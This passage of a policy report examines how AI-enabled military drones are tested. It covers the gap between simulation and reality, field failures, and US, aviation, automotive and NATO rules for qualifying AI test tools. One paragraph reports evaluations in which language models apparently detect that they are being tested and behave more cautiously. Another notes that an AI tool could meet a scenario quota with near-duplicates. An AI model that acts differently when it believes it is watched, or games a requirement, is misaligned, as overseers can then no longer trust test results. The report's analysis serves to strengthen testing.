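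A better search or a second AI judge would not reveal failures caused by jamming, because no run in this simulator includes jamming. Human testers who use the simulator would miss these failures too.

### From simulation to a real F-16

The best-known military attempt to move AI from simulation to flight used the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16. In December 2022, more than two years after an AI agent had beaten a human pilot in simulation, agents from four organisations flew the aircraft over several days, with a safety pilot on board. The opponents and weapons were still simulated. In DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), programme manager Ryan Hefron said the team had no major issues but "did encounter some differences compared to simulation-based results". DARPA did not say what the differences were, so outsiders cannot tell whether they were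 trivial or dangerous.

The team made 21 test flights by September 2023 and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024). It is unknown how many of those changes corrected for the gap between simulation and real flight. The team ended that period with dogfights against a crewed F-16, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Officials said the safety pilots did not have to take over during the dogfights. Josh Wallin, by contrast, described pilots who kept switching the program off, though he may have been describing other flights.

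Even if all 21 flights had no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate would still be about 13%, and that assumes the software stayed the same throughout.

The flights also tested only part of the gap between simulation and reality. According to *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the X-62A flew only air-to-air missions, without real-world sensors, uncooperative adversaries, or a contested environment. The results are therefore evidence that software trained in simulation can control a real jet, but not that it could distinguish a target from a decoy.

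A later project, Have Remy, used the same aircraft to test agents that evade missiles. Aerospace America describes how Lockheed Martin and students at the Air Force's test pilot school trained dozens of agents in simplified simulations with randomised conditions. The best agents moved on to more realistic simulators, and at least five flew against simulated missiles in about half a dozen live tests in autumn 2025. They mostly flew as expected, but one turned left by banking right and pushing the nose down, which left the crew floating out of their seats. It is unknown whether that manoeuvre had appeared in simulation. A student watching it in a ground simulator would not have felt the forces, so it might have seemed less strange.

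The participants all agreed that the agents had transferred successfully from simulation to flight. They had not set out to measure how many missiles the agents avoided, so their agreement is a judgement about the training method and provides little evidence of how well the aircraft would survive.

### Field failures in 2025 and 2026

Press reports and company statements describe many failures of newer military drones. Most involved launch, flight or communication, and few involved target selection. It is not known whether simulated tests had missed the fault in any of these incidents.

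The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme is developing semi-autonomous drones to accompany crewed fighters. On 6 April 2026 one of these drones, a YFQ-42A, crashed shortly after take-off in California. Nobody was hurt. In *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026), the manufacturer, General Atomics, blamed the crash on the autopilot miscalculating the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The autopilot was a new design, according to Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*.

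The autopilot was also separate from the "AI pilot" that chooses the manoeuvres, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* explains. Tests of the AI pilot's decisions alone could therefore have missed the fault. A full simulation could also have missed the fault if it used the same wrong calculation of the aircraft's weight as the autopilot.

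General Atomics corrected the software, and flights resumed in May. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the programme, said in Breaking Defense's *General Atomics CCA drone returns to flight* that the response "validates our approach to accept acquisition/test risk instead of operational risk". That is a reasonable argument for an uncrewed prototype over a desert, where a crash destroys an aircraft but reveals a fault before the drone is used in combat.

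The competing drone, Anduril's YFQ-44A, was semi-autonomous from its first flight. The company said this would let it "leapfrog" parts of the testing process (Losey, 2025, *Anduril nears first drone wingman flight, promises early autonomy*). Anduril had won the Air Force contract by July 2026 (Novelly, 2026, *Anduril pitches a robot wingman for US Army helicopters*), and the drone had flown alongside F-35 fighters by September (Newdick, 2026, *Anduril's YFQ-44A Fury CCA Has Flown Alongside F-35s*). These milestones do not show how often the autonomy fails.

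Other Anduril systems had failed in tests in 2025. In November, an aircraft released an Altius drone over Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, and the drone fell 8,000 feet to the ground. A second Altius spiralled down in a separate test. OODA Loop's *US defense firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* attributes both accounts to an Air Force test summary seen by Reuters. Air Force Special Operations Command confirmed the test took place but declined to say more, according to DroneXL (2025).

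More than a dozen drone boats running Anduril's Lattice software stopped during a Navy exercise in May because they did not follow their instructions, according to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*. Crews spent the night towing boats to shore. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, a hostile blog post that quotes The Wall Street Journal, says Navy personnel accused Anduril representatives of misguiding the military. The Navy said the exercise was safe.

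In *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, Chomsky reports the company's reply that "we do fail … a lot" and that reporters had picked a few setbacks out of thousands of tests a year. Anduril said it had fixed the boats' software before testing resumed. It also said it had found and fixed the cause of an uncontrolled spin in its Ghost X helicopter drone, which Army units then flew for more than 1,200 hours in a year. The company is right that a failure rate can't be calculated from a list of crashes, but to calculate one, readers would need Anduril to publish how many of its tests failed as well as how many it ran.

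Anduril's account of Ukraine is more informative about the simulation gap. The company acknowledged that early in the war Altius and Ghost struggled against Russian electronic warfare, which left many drones with hit rates of 10% to 15%. Its engineers then worked alongside Ukrainian units and substantially redesigned Ghost. The difficulty came from active enemy interference, and it is unknown whether Anduril had tried to simulate that beforehand.

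Two more accidents involved Navy drone boats from other companies. In a July 2025 test off California with boats from Saronic and BlackSea, one company's boat stalled and the other's hit its side, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. Weeks earlier, a BlackSea boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), a Reuters story in Dawn, cites a person with direct knowledge who blamed software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and outside autonomy software.

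A simulation that tested each company's software separately could not have revealed a fault in how the programs communicated. The Navy and both boat makers declined to comment on the accidents. The Pentagon paused a contract with L3Harris, which supplied autonomy software for some of the boats, but did not explain why. L3Harris said it stood behind the safety of its product.

The evidence closest to combat concerns the HX-2, an attack drone from the German company Helsing. It can identify a target by itself, but a pilot has to confirm the target before it attacks, so in this use it is semi-autonomous. Ukraine paused further orders after front-line tests, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *Ukraine pauses further orders of German Helsing drones after test problems* (Kutielieva and Balachuk, 2026). In one set of trials only 25% of the drones launched, which sources blamed on mechanical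 problems with the catapult. Militarnyi's *WELT* gives the 25% figure and cites a report in the German newspaper Die Welt that the HX-2 hit its target in 5 of 14 cases.

UNN's *Ukraine postpones new Helsing drone orders due to testing issues* reports that Helsing rejected many of Bloomberg's conclusions, including the high rate of failed take-offs, and called the documented hit rate "encouraging". Fourteen attacks, five of them hits, are too few to settle the dispute. If the attacks were independent, that result would be compatible with a true hit rate anywhere from about 13% to 65%.

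A German reporter later watched a crew use the drone near Pokrovsk. The motor failed at the first attempt. After the launch, the sky clouded over, the pilot had trouble navigating and the crew aborted the mission. On a later flight in better weather, the drone hit a truck. DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026) also includes Helsing's reply that too few HX-2s had flown at the front for a fundamental assessment, and that it was adapting them to the enemy's changing electronic warfare. A simulator can include both cloud and jamming, but the crew's experience shows why it matters how realistically they are simulated.

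### The case for physical test ranges

Cummings, a former US Navy pilot who now studies autonomy at George Mason University, argues that governments should invest in physical test ranges for military AI. In her paper, published by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, she uses self-driving cars as evidence because armed forces rarely disclose how their AI fails. She sorts the cars' 2023 crashes in California into four groups.

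| Type of crash | Share | Did developers anticipate it? |
|---|---|---|
| Possible false detection, such as braking for an obstacle that is not there | 50% | No |
| Poor response to unexpected actions by others | 33% | No |
| Missed detection | 10% | Yes |
| Planning mistake | 7% | Yes |

According to Cummings, the two largest groups of failures appeared only after companies put the cars on real roads. She concludes that testing weapons only in simulation could miss similar failures.

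The 50% figure is less certain than it looks. It counts self-driving cars that other drivers hit from behind after sudden braking, and about 30% of crashes between human drivers are also of this kind. Some of the self-driving cars may have braked for good reason. Cummings also argues, partly from GPT-4 results, that language models reason too poorly to be used in weapons. GPT-4 is far behind today's models, but her case for physical testing does not depend on this argument.

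These failures appeared on public streets, not on a closed range. A range contains only the walls, dummies and vehicles that someone put there, so its designers can overlook the same situations as the designers of a simulator. For a weapon, the closest equivalent to driving in San Francisco would be use in combat, where a failure can kill people. Still, a range has real dust, light, vibration and radio interference, so it can reveal unsuspected errors in the simulated physics.

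The main argument against relying on live tests is that they are too few to find rare failures. Flying 3,000 live tests would take 300 days, and the drone's software would probably change many times in that period. *Exiting the Simulation* points out that simulation can cover a far wider range of unusual cases. Live tests also need crews, airspace and expendable drones. Cummings accepts that test ranges are expensive and suggests that governments and companies share the cost. The Air Force Research Laboratory says engineers could change the AI software on board the X-62A within minutes, which saves some of the expense.

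The need for secrecy can also make field tests less realistic. Foreign satellites can observe an open-air test, and receivers can record its radio signals, so an armed force may be reluctant to use its newest jammers or decoys. Sharing the range with other countries would spread the cost, but it would also let more people see any failures.

A few live flights can show that a simulator is wrong. Suppose it predicts that a drone will fail on 1% of flights, and the real drone fails on 3 of 20 in the same conditions. If the prediction were correct, the chance of seeing at least that many failures would be about 1 in 1,000. Twenty flights without a failure would be much weaker evidence that the simulator is right, because that result would also be likely if the true failure rate were 2% or 3%.

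Evaluations in 2026 found signs that leading language models can detect when they are being tested. If weapons software built on a language model behaves more cautiously when it detects a test, a good result may not carry over to the field, even when the simulator reproduces the physics correctly.

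## What do test rules and certification standards require of an AI test tool?

US rules for weapons testing cover the data, simulators and software that testers use, but include little about approving an AI model that writes or scores the tests. Civil aviation has a fuller procedure called tool qualification, in which a developer shows that a software tool is reliable enough for the checking task it replaces. It does not by itself bind weapons programmes, but it is a useful guide to what approving an AI model that generates test scenarios would involve.

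### Test data that developers never see

The US Department of Defense (DoD), which the Trump administration prefers to call the Department of War (DoW), set the procedures for operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems in Manual 5000.101 (DoD, 2024). The manual took effect in December 2024 and was still on DoW's official list of manuals, with no changes, in July 2026. DoD issued the manual and its parent rule, Instruction 5000.98 (DoD, 2024), on the same day. A software instruction of September 2026 still refers testers to the parent rule.

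The manual distinguishes four sets of data. Developers train the AI on the first and tune it on the second, and they share the third with testers. Testers keep the fourth, the independent test dataset, to themselves. It must not contain any item from the other three and must represent operational conditions, with some examples that resemble the training data and some that don't. It "may contain real data, synthetic data, or both", so an AI model may generate some or all of it.

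Withholding the test data stops developers from tuning the drone to pass a test they have already seen, but it doesn't fix gaps that the training and test data share. Suppose the drone's vision software misreads 1% of ordinary images and 40% of images with smoke, and 5% of the images it will see in use contain smoke. In a representative set of 10,000 images, 500 contain smoke, and the software misreads 2.95% overall. If an image generator puts smoke in only 10 of the 10,000, the measured error rate drops to 1.04%. The generated set still meets the rules on secrecy and overlap, because the developers have never seen it and none of its images appear in the training data. It fails only the requirement to represent operational conditions, and testers would have to notice that too few images contain smoke.

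Keeping the test images secret may also protect less than it appears to. If the developers produce extra training images with the same generator that made the test images, they can make a set much like the withheld one without seeing it. The generator may also supply the labels, and if it labels plumbers' trucks as rocket launchers, a drone that attacks those trucks will score well.

Testers can address part of this under the manual's existing text. Their plans must state which data are real and which are synthetic, and each dataset needs a data card, which can describe its sources and labelling. Testers could record the generator's name and version there. DoD also suggests two ways to measure whether the data are adequate. One is how much the test data differ from the training data. A large difference could falsely reassure testers, since two datasets can look very different and both lack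 smoke. The other is how closely the test data match the operational environment, which is the right comparison but requires data from the field. The manual does not prohibit testers from using the same generator as the developers.

The manual leaves out generative AI, reinforcement learning and other advanced methods, and DoD plans to update it when test procedures for them mature. This exclusion seems to concern the system under test. The manual covers vision software trained on labelled images but not flight software trained by trial and error, a method used for many dogfighting and missile-evasion programs. Testers must use automation "to the maximum extent possible" to plan and run tests. One way to comply would be to have a language model write scenarios, but the manual has no procedure for checking that model.

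DoD also recommends differential testing, which looks for faults by comparing the outputs of similar implementations. This method cannot detect a fault when the implementations give the same wrong answer, which is Popov and Littlewood's worst case.

### Accrediting the simulator

Accreditation is an official decision that a model or simulation is acceptable for a stated use. DoD Instruction 5000.61, reissued in September 2024, requires it for all models, simulations and "associated data" that support the department's decisions (DoD, 2024). The autonomy guidebook still referred testers to the instruction a year later.

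Suppose testers want to use a virtual village to estimate how often the attack drone hits bystanders at dusk. They have to state this purpose and the criteria the simulator must meet, record its version and the sources of its data, check it against the real world, and describe its limitations. If they later want to use the simulator to test the drone in a sandstorm, they need a new decision on whether they can use it for that.

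Stricter rules apply when simulated results replace live ones in an operational test. DoD's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (Manual 5000.102, 2024), which is also on the July 2026 list, requires the agency running the test to accredit the simulator. The agency can do so only after engineers have validated the simulator for the relevant part of the operating conditions, using live data to estimate how uncertain its results are.

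This restricts what a search tool can contribute. Tools such as RAPT and adaptive stress testing tend to move towards unusual conditions, where live data is likely to be scarce and the simulator may not be accredited. A failure there is still a good reason to send the drone to a test range, but passes have no official standing, however many there are. If 2,000 of 3,000 runs without a failure took place outside the validated conditions, only 1,000 would count, and the upper bound on the failure rate within the validated conditions would rise from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000.

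These rules may not directly cover the AI model that writes the scenarios. DoD defines a model as a representation of "a system, entity, phenomenon, or process", and a language model that proposes villages and weather does not clearly fit this definition. However, its scenarios could reasonably count as associated data, which also need accreditation. An AI model that plays the enemy fits the definition more clearly because it represents foreign forces, and the Defense Intelligence Agency has the final decision on whether such a representation is valid. The agency can compare a simulated radar with what it knows of the real one, but an AI opponent that changes its tactics from run to run would be much harder to validate.

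The instruction defines validation as finding out how accurately a simulation and its data represent the real world for the intended use. An inaccurate scenario, such as one in which a person walks through a wall, is fairly easy to reject under this definition, but a missing scenario is harder to notice. In a set of 3,000 scenarios without smoke, every scenario may be accurate. A careful official could still refuse to accredit the set because the drone is intended to operate in places that include villages on fire, but only if the official thought of smoke.

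### What the 2025 guidebooks advise

The two guidebooks on developmental testing are advice, so a programme can depart from them. In the autonomy guidebook, the Department of Defense recommends several automated generators, including automatic domain randomization, tools that search for performance boundaries, and simulated enemies controlled by AI. Each recommendation comes with cautions:

| Method | Caution in the guidebook |
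|---|---|
| Automatic domain randomization | Biases in the randomisation can skew results, and choosing realistic ranges takes expertise |
| Boundary search | The models and simulations must be sufficiently representative |
| AI-controlled enemies | Assumptions about the enemy may not match real threats |

These warnings are sensible, but the sections on these methods give no procedure for validating the generator. They lack guidance, for instance, on how to measure a randomiser's bias, how much is acceptable or who should decide. The guidebook has more detailed advice on simulators, which testers should check against physical tests and update as the weapon changes. Its scope also excludes the testing of AI "that performs other roles, external to autonomous systems". A scenario generator is outside the drone, so the guidebook may never have been meant to cover it.

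The Department of Defense's February 2025 guidebook on AI-enabled systems leaves generative AI to future editions, along with a fuller treatment of reinforcement learning and more detail on accrediting data and models. It treats AI that follows hand-written rules as "just software", for which ordinary software testing is enough. On that view, a table of weather settings produced by a simple program would need no special checks, but a language model that produced the same table would be a new problem that the guidebook does not yet cover.

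### The September 2026 rule on AI-written software

The newest US rule, DoW's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), covers tests written by AI, at least when they are code. Issued as Instruction 8430.01, it took effect on 8 September 2026. It applies to nearly all of the department's software, including software inside weapons, but exempts early research and prototypes until they enter acquisition or operational use.

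*Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reported that the Pentagon wanted teams to adopt AI with confidence while managing the risks. Developers remain accountable for AI-written code, which counts as "unverified input". A person must approve AI-written changes to any function critical to safety or security. AI-written scripts and automated tests need the same review as human-written code, or a similar one.

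A reviewer who follows this rule would examine the script that makes two simulated people step out from behind a wall, and would probably notice if it placed them inside the wall. But code review checks existing scripts for mistakes, so each of 3,000 scripts could pass even if none includes smoke or an armed shepherd. It is also unclear whether scenarios count as code if the language model writes them in English and conventional software turns them into simulator settings.

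The most useful provision for shared blind spots is DoW's requirement that software teams record the models, versions and significant datasets "used to generate or test software" and keep this record with the other evidence on the software. An evaluator could then find out whether the same language model wrote both the drone's navigation code and the tests for that code. Outside reviewers could not easily do this before, especially when the code and tests came from different suppliers. But the instruction does not forbid using the same model for both, or require anyone to measure the effect of doing so.

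The instruction also requires operational testers to accept automated test results as evidence if the results are validated and have "sufficient operational fidelity". This could save a lot of repeated work, but the instruction does not define validation for a test that one AI wrote and another scored, so someone has to decide what it means. For cybersecurity, however, automated checks supply only part of the evidence, and the government must still run its own independent tests from time to time.

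### How civil aviation qualifies a tool

Aircraft makers have long used software to write and check other software. The main guidance for airborne software is DO-178C, published in 2011 by the US standards body RTCA. Under DO-178C, a tool must be qualified if it removes, reduces or automates a required step and nobody checks its output. DO-178C also determines how much evidence the tool needs, and a companion document, DO-330, describes how to provide it.

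DO-178C sorts tools by the harm they could do. Criterion 1 covers tools whose output becomes part of the aircraft's software, such as a program that turns diagrams into code, because they could insert an error. Criterion 3 covers tools that could only fail to detect an error, such as a program that runs tests and compares the results with expected values. Criterion 2 covers the same kind of tool as Criterion 3, but applies when the developer also uses its results to justify dropping or reducing some other step. For example, a developer might use a tool that analyses code for certain faults and then skip some of the tests for the same faults.

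The criterion and the consequences of a software failure together determine the tool qualification level (TQL). The levels range from TQL-1, the most demanding, to TQL-5, the least demanding.

| Worst consequence of a software failure | Criterion 1: could insert an error | Criterion 2: could miss an error and replaces other steps | Criterion 3: could miss an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
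| Hazardous | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| Major | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Minor | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

Tool qualification levels (TQLs) differ greatly in how much work they require. At TQL-5, the developer writes down what the tool must do, installs it where it will run and tests it against those requirements. The vendor does not have to show how it built the tool. TQL-4 also requires evidence about the tool's own requirements and development, and TQL-1 is about as demanding as the standard for the most critical flight software.

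Tools that can only miss errors face lighter requirements than tools that can introduce them. A code generator can put a dangerous error into an aircraft by itself. A checking tool does harm only if it misses an error that someone else has made, and another check may still catch that error. Suppose a piece of software has a 1 in 100 chance of containing a dangerous error, and the tool misses one such error in ten. If the two are independent, the chance that the software contains a dangerous error and the tool misses it is 1 in 1,000. Criterion 2 exists because this reasoning is weaker when the developer drops the other checks.

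The same multiplication fails when the tool's errors are correlated with the software's. If the tool misses eight in ten of the errors that this kind of software tends to contain, an error gets through 1 time in 125. The criteria do not account for this. The level depends on what the tool does and how critical the software is, so a tool that shares a base model with the system under test gets the same level as one that has nothing in common with it. This simplification was probably reasonable for tools that compare numbers, but it is harder to defend for an AI judge that may have learned what a civilian looks like from the same images as the drone.

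DO-178C requires some checks to be independent, meaning that someone other than the developer carries them out, but it allows a tool to take that person's place. An AI judge could therefore count as independent of the drone's developers even if it shared a base model with the drone.

### Applying the aviation rules to a scenario generator

Suppose an armed force wants to use a language model to write the test scenarios for its attack drone, and decides to follow DO-330 voluntarily. It would have to work through these steps:

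1. **Does the tool need qualification?** It does not if engineers check everything it produces. They can check whether each scenario is realistic and matches a requirement. They also have to check whether the set is complete, which in civil aviation they do partly by measuring how much of the code the tests run. This measure often exposes gaps in tests of ordinary software, because an untested condition usually has its own lines of code. A neural network performs much the same arithmetic on every image, so a single picture can run nearly all of its code. The measure would be close to 100% with or without smoke.

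2. **Which criterion applies?** If the scenarios are an addition to the usual tests, the generator can only miss errors, and criterion 3 applies. If the armed force cuts its live flights from 200 to 20 because the generated tests went well, criterion 2 applies. If developers retrain the drone on the scenarios, the generator's output shapes the drone's software and could put errors into it, so there is a good argument for criterion 1. The same language model could fall under all three within a month.

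3. **Which level applies?** Civil aviation bases its levels on danger to the aircraft and the people on board or below, and has no category for attacking the wrong person. By analogy, the consequence is catastrophic. The level is then TQL-5 for extra tests, TQL-4 if they replace live flights and TQL-1 if the scenarios also serve as training data.

4. **What must the tool do?** "Produce every condition in which the drone might fail" is what the tester wants, but nobody can test the tool against it without already knowing those conditions. "Produce at least 50 scenarios for every combination on this list of light, weather and bystanders" is testable. But then completeness depends on the people who wrote the list, and a short conventional program could produce the combinations just as well.

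5. **Does the tool meet its requirements?** A tester who runs the same prompt twice will usually get two different sets of scenarios, so a good result on Monday does not show what the model will do on Tuesday.

6. **What happens after a change?** A new version of the model needs a fresh assessment, and so may a new prompt. If the vendor updates the model on its own servers every few weeks, the qualification could be out of date before the drone's tests are finished.

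The repeatability problem in the fifth step is easier to solve than it may seem. DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, allowed qualification only for deterministic tools, which give the same output for the same input in the same environment. The US Federal Aviation Administration later gave its staff a looser interpretation, under which the output could vary as long as the developer could show that every possible variation was correct. An armed force could also run a fixed copy of the model on its own computers, with random choices switched off. Or it could generate the scenarios once, have people review them and keep the approved set as a fixed document. The model would then not need to produce the same set again.

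Another option is a statistical requirement, which works for a tool whose output changes every time. Suppose the tool must include at least 10 smoke scenarios in 95% of its batches. If 59 independent batches in a row all include that many, the tool has met the requirement with 95% confidence, by the same arithmetic as for rare failures (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048).

But all of these solutions need a named condition to check, such as smoke, so the fourth step is the real obstacle. A language model is attractive for designing tests because it might suggest conditions that nobody listed, and a written requirement cannot describe that ability. TQL-4 would be even harder to meet because it requires evidence of how the vendor specified and developed the tool. A general-purpose language model learned to write scenarios as a by-product of training on a lot of text, and its vendor probably never wrote a requirement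 for that task.

An AI judge would be easier to qualify than a generator because testers can state what the judge must detect, show it recordings with known answers and count its mistakes. However, failures planted in those recordings may not resemble the failures it will miss in practice.

### How the car industry does it

Under ISO 26262, the main functional-safety standard for road vehicles, engineers first ask whether a fault in the tool could introduce an error into the car or let one go undetected. Either possibility puts the tool in the same category. They then estimate how likely it is that other measures would prevent or detect the tool's mistake. The tool gets a tool confidence level of 1 if their confidence in those measures is high, 2 if it is medium, and 3 if it is lower. A tool at level 1 needs no qualification.

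This approach deals with shared blind spots better than the aviation criteria do, because engineers have to consider what happens after the tool makes a mistake. If the scenario generator leaves out smoke, they may have good reason to expect someone to notice when an independent team designs live tests from combat reports. They have little reason to expect this when the drone's supplier also provides the AI judge, the simulator and the generator, so the generator should then get level 3. However, the engineers' confidence is a judgement, and a team that has overlooked smoke is also likely to be overconfident that someone else will remember it.

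At levels 2 and 3, the standard accepts four kinds of evidence: a good record in earlier use, an assessment of how the vendor developed the tool, tests of the tool, and development under a safety standard. For the most safety-critical functions at level 3, it favours tests and development under a safety standard. Earlier use normally counts only if it involved the same version in a comparable job, so this kind of evidence is poorly suited to a language model that changes often. Testing is probably the most practical option, but it again raises the problem of stating what the generator must produce.

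### Standards for AI in aircraft and in defence

SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE are also jointly writing an aviation standard for machine learning, ARP6983/ED-324, which was still a draft in 2025. The drafts cover machine learning inside aeronautical products, and the first edition is for models that learn from labelled data and stay fixed once in service. Like Manual 5000.101, the standard therefore leaves out the kind of AI most likely to write test scenarios. It could still help testers indirectly, because the developers of a learned component would have to define the conditions in which it is meant to work and show that their data cover those conditions. Testers could then check a generator's scenarios against the same definition.

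The UK Ministry of Defence published the first part of its directive JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in November 2024. The directive covers AI throughout the ministry's work, including autonomous systems, and makes named senior people responsible for its safe and ethical use. Because it is not limited to AI inside weapons, it should also cover a language model that writes test scenarios for the ministry. However, it sets governance rules and has no equivalent of the aviation levels.

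In 2021, NATO members agreed on six principles for the responsible use of AI, including reliability and traceability. In 2023, NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board began work on a certification standard to help members and companies apply them. The principles are too general to determine whether a particular test tool is good enough. NATO also has technical standards for drones, such as STANAG 4703 on the airworthiness of light fixed-wing aircraft. These standards help establish that a drone is safe to fly, but not that it chooses the right target.

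| Document | Does it bind weapons programmes? | What it covers in an AI test tool |
|---|---|---|
| DoD Manual 5000.101 | Yes, in the US | Withheld test data, which AI may write |
| DoD Instruction 5000.61 and DoD Manual 5000.102 | Yes, in the US | Simulators, simulated enemies and associated data |
| DoW Instruction 8430.01 | Yes, in the US, after the prototype stage | AI-written test code, and records of the models used |
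| 2025 guidebooks | No, they are advice | Cautions about automated generators |
| DO-178C and DO-330 | Only where a contract or a military airworthiness authority adopts them | Any tool that replaces a check |
| ISO 26262 | No, it is a model from the car industry | Any tool whose mistakes could affect safety |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | No, and still a draft in 2025 | Nothing directly |
| JSP 936 | Yes, in the UK | Responsibility for AI in general |
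| NATO principles | They are political commitments | Nothing specific |
| NATO technical standards | Where a member adopts them | Nothing specific |

### Can the old rules be stretched?

There is a good case for extending the existing rules instead of writing new ones. Instruction 5000.61 already covers the data that go into a simulation, and the 2026 software instruction covers AI-written test code. Neither depends on a particular kind of AI. In the autonomy guidebook, the Department of Defense argues that policy lasts longer if it sets outcomes and processes instead of technical thresholds. Its example is Directive 3000.09, which needed only small changes when officials revised it in 2023, after a decade of rapid progress in AI. The department also warns that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. If a rule required 50 smoke scenarios, an AI tool might write 50 versions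 of one scenario, much like the drone scenarios with a "Similar Flavor" that a language model wrote for Duvvuru and colleagues.

Rule-writers have acknowledged some of the gaps. The operational test manual excludes generative AI, and the February 2025 guidebook leaves it for later. DoW's *AI & Agentic Workflow Design and Governance*, advice for the department's software teams, warns that teams are deploying AI assistants and agents faster than governance can keep up. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, examine whether procurement rules can keep pace with systems whose data and models keep changing. GAO, the congressional auditor, has also recommended changes to test policy, though mainly to involve testers earlier and make testing more iterative.

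The existing rules could probably cover most of what is needed. Officials can accredit a set of generated scenarios, freeze it and record which model wrote it without any new policy. None of the binding US rules described here requires a comparison between the models behind the weapon and the models behind its tests. The record required since September 2026 would make this comparison fairly easy for software. A short amendment could require testers to make the comparison and explain how they would notice a failure that both sets of models miss. A rule on how complete the scenarios must be would be much harder to write, because it would need a list of conditions, and the people writing it could also leave out a condition such as smoke.

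## Where do the rules require human judgment?

Arguments about human judgment and autonomous weapons are mostly about whether a person should choose or approve each target. But long before any attack, people also have to judge the evidence that a weapon is fit for use. A rule can ensure one kind of judgment and neglect the other. Suppose an operator must confirm every target for the attack drone, but a language model wrote its test scenarios, an AI judge scored the runs, and an official approved a summary without watching a single recording. A person would control each attack, although nobody had examined how the drone behaves. Conversely, a ship's gun might shoot down missiles without anyone approving each target, after years of tests that engineers designed and scored by hand.

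A commander's judgment about using force also depends on how well someone has judged the evidence about the weapon. A commander who sends the drone to a village at dusk relies on someone's assurance that it recognises civilians in that light. If the assurance is wrong, the commander still exercises judgment, but bases it on false information.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Its best-known rule requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". US officials have explained that the level can vary with the weapon and the situation, and that a person does not have to approve every attack. A commander could exercise judgment by choosing the area, hour and type of target before launching a drone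 that finds the target itself.

The directive requires rigorous verification and validation of hardware and software, and realistic developmental and operational testing. The weapon should work as expected against an enemy who adapts, and finish an attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or ask the operator for instructions.

An autonomous weapon also needs approval from three senior officials at each of two points.

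| Stage | Who must approve | What they need to know about testing |
|---|---|---|
| Before formal development | Under Secretary for Policy, Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Plans exist for V&V and testing under realistic conditions |
| Before fielding | Under Secretary for Policy, Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment, Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | V&V and testing have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions |

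The directive therefore gives named people the final judgment on the evidence. But officials at this level cannot watch 3,000 recordings, so they depend on what testers and staff tell them. The directive does not require a person to choose the test conditions or score the runs. A programme could let AI do both and still comply, as long as the testing was rigorous and realistic.

Several kinds of weapon do not need the senior approvals. The largest group is semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode. The others are:

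- supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, if they engage only objects such as missiles;
- supervised systems that protect uncrewed vehicles in the same way;
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against objects, such as a jammer.

These weapons still need testing and a legal review. In cases of urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the senior approvals, but not the legal review.

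The exemption from senior approval for semi-autonomous weapons could cause problems when the software changes. If an operator confirms each target a drone selects, testers may reasonably tolerate some recognition errors because the operator should catch them. If an update removes the confirmation step, the drone becomes an autonomous weapon and needs senior approval. Its earlier test results are then weaker evidence than they appear, because the operator was responsible for part of the drone's success.

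The directive's definitions are also in dispute. In July, Tan (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means and called for an update, which suggests the Pentagon had not settled the matter by then.

### The June 2026 order and the bill in Congress

In June 2026, President Trump directed the military and national security agencies to adopt AI faster, according to *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026). The most likely effect on weapons review is indirect. If programmes produce more AI-enabled weapons and update them more often, the same few officials and lawyers have to judge more evidence in less time, which gives them a stronger reason to accept machine-written summaries.

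The U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 8 June, would write much of Directive 3000.09 into law. The bill went to the Armed Services Committee. It keeps the directive's two approval stages and assigns them to the same officials, but it is stricter in several ways.

A defensive system would lose its exemption if it covered a densely populated area or essential civilian infrastructure. The officials would then have to certify that the system can tell military targets from civilians in cluttered surroundings. A variant of an approved weapon would need a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differed materially. Tests would have to represent civilians realistically, including how they act and react. A drone that lost its communications link could not select and attack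 targets that an operator had not already chosen.

The requirement for realistic civilians applies to scenario generators. A generator whose civilians only stand still or walk would not meet it, and a reviewer could notice this by looking at a few dozen runs. Missing behaviour would again be harder to spot, because the requirement doesn't list the behaviours a reviewer should check for.

The U.S. Senate bill would make a designated commander accountable for each engagement or class of engagements, however much AI contributed to the choice of target, but it would give nobody a comparable duty for the choice of test scenarios. Like the directive, it calls for "automated testing tools" whenever feasible after fielding, and it doesn't set out how to check those tools.

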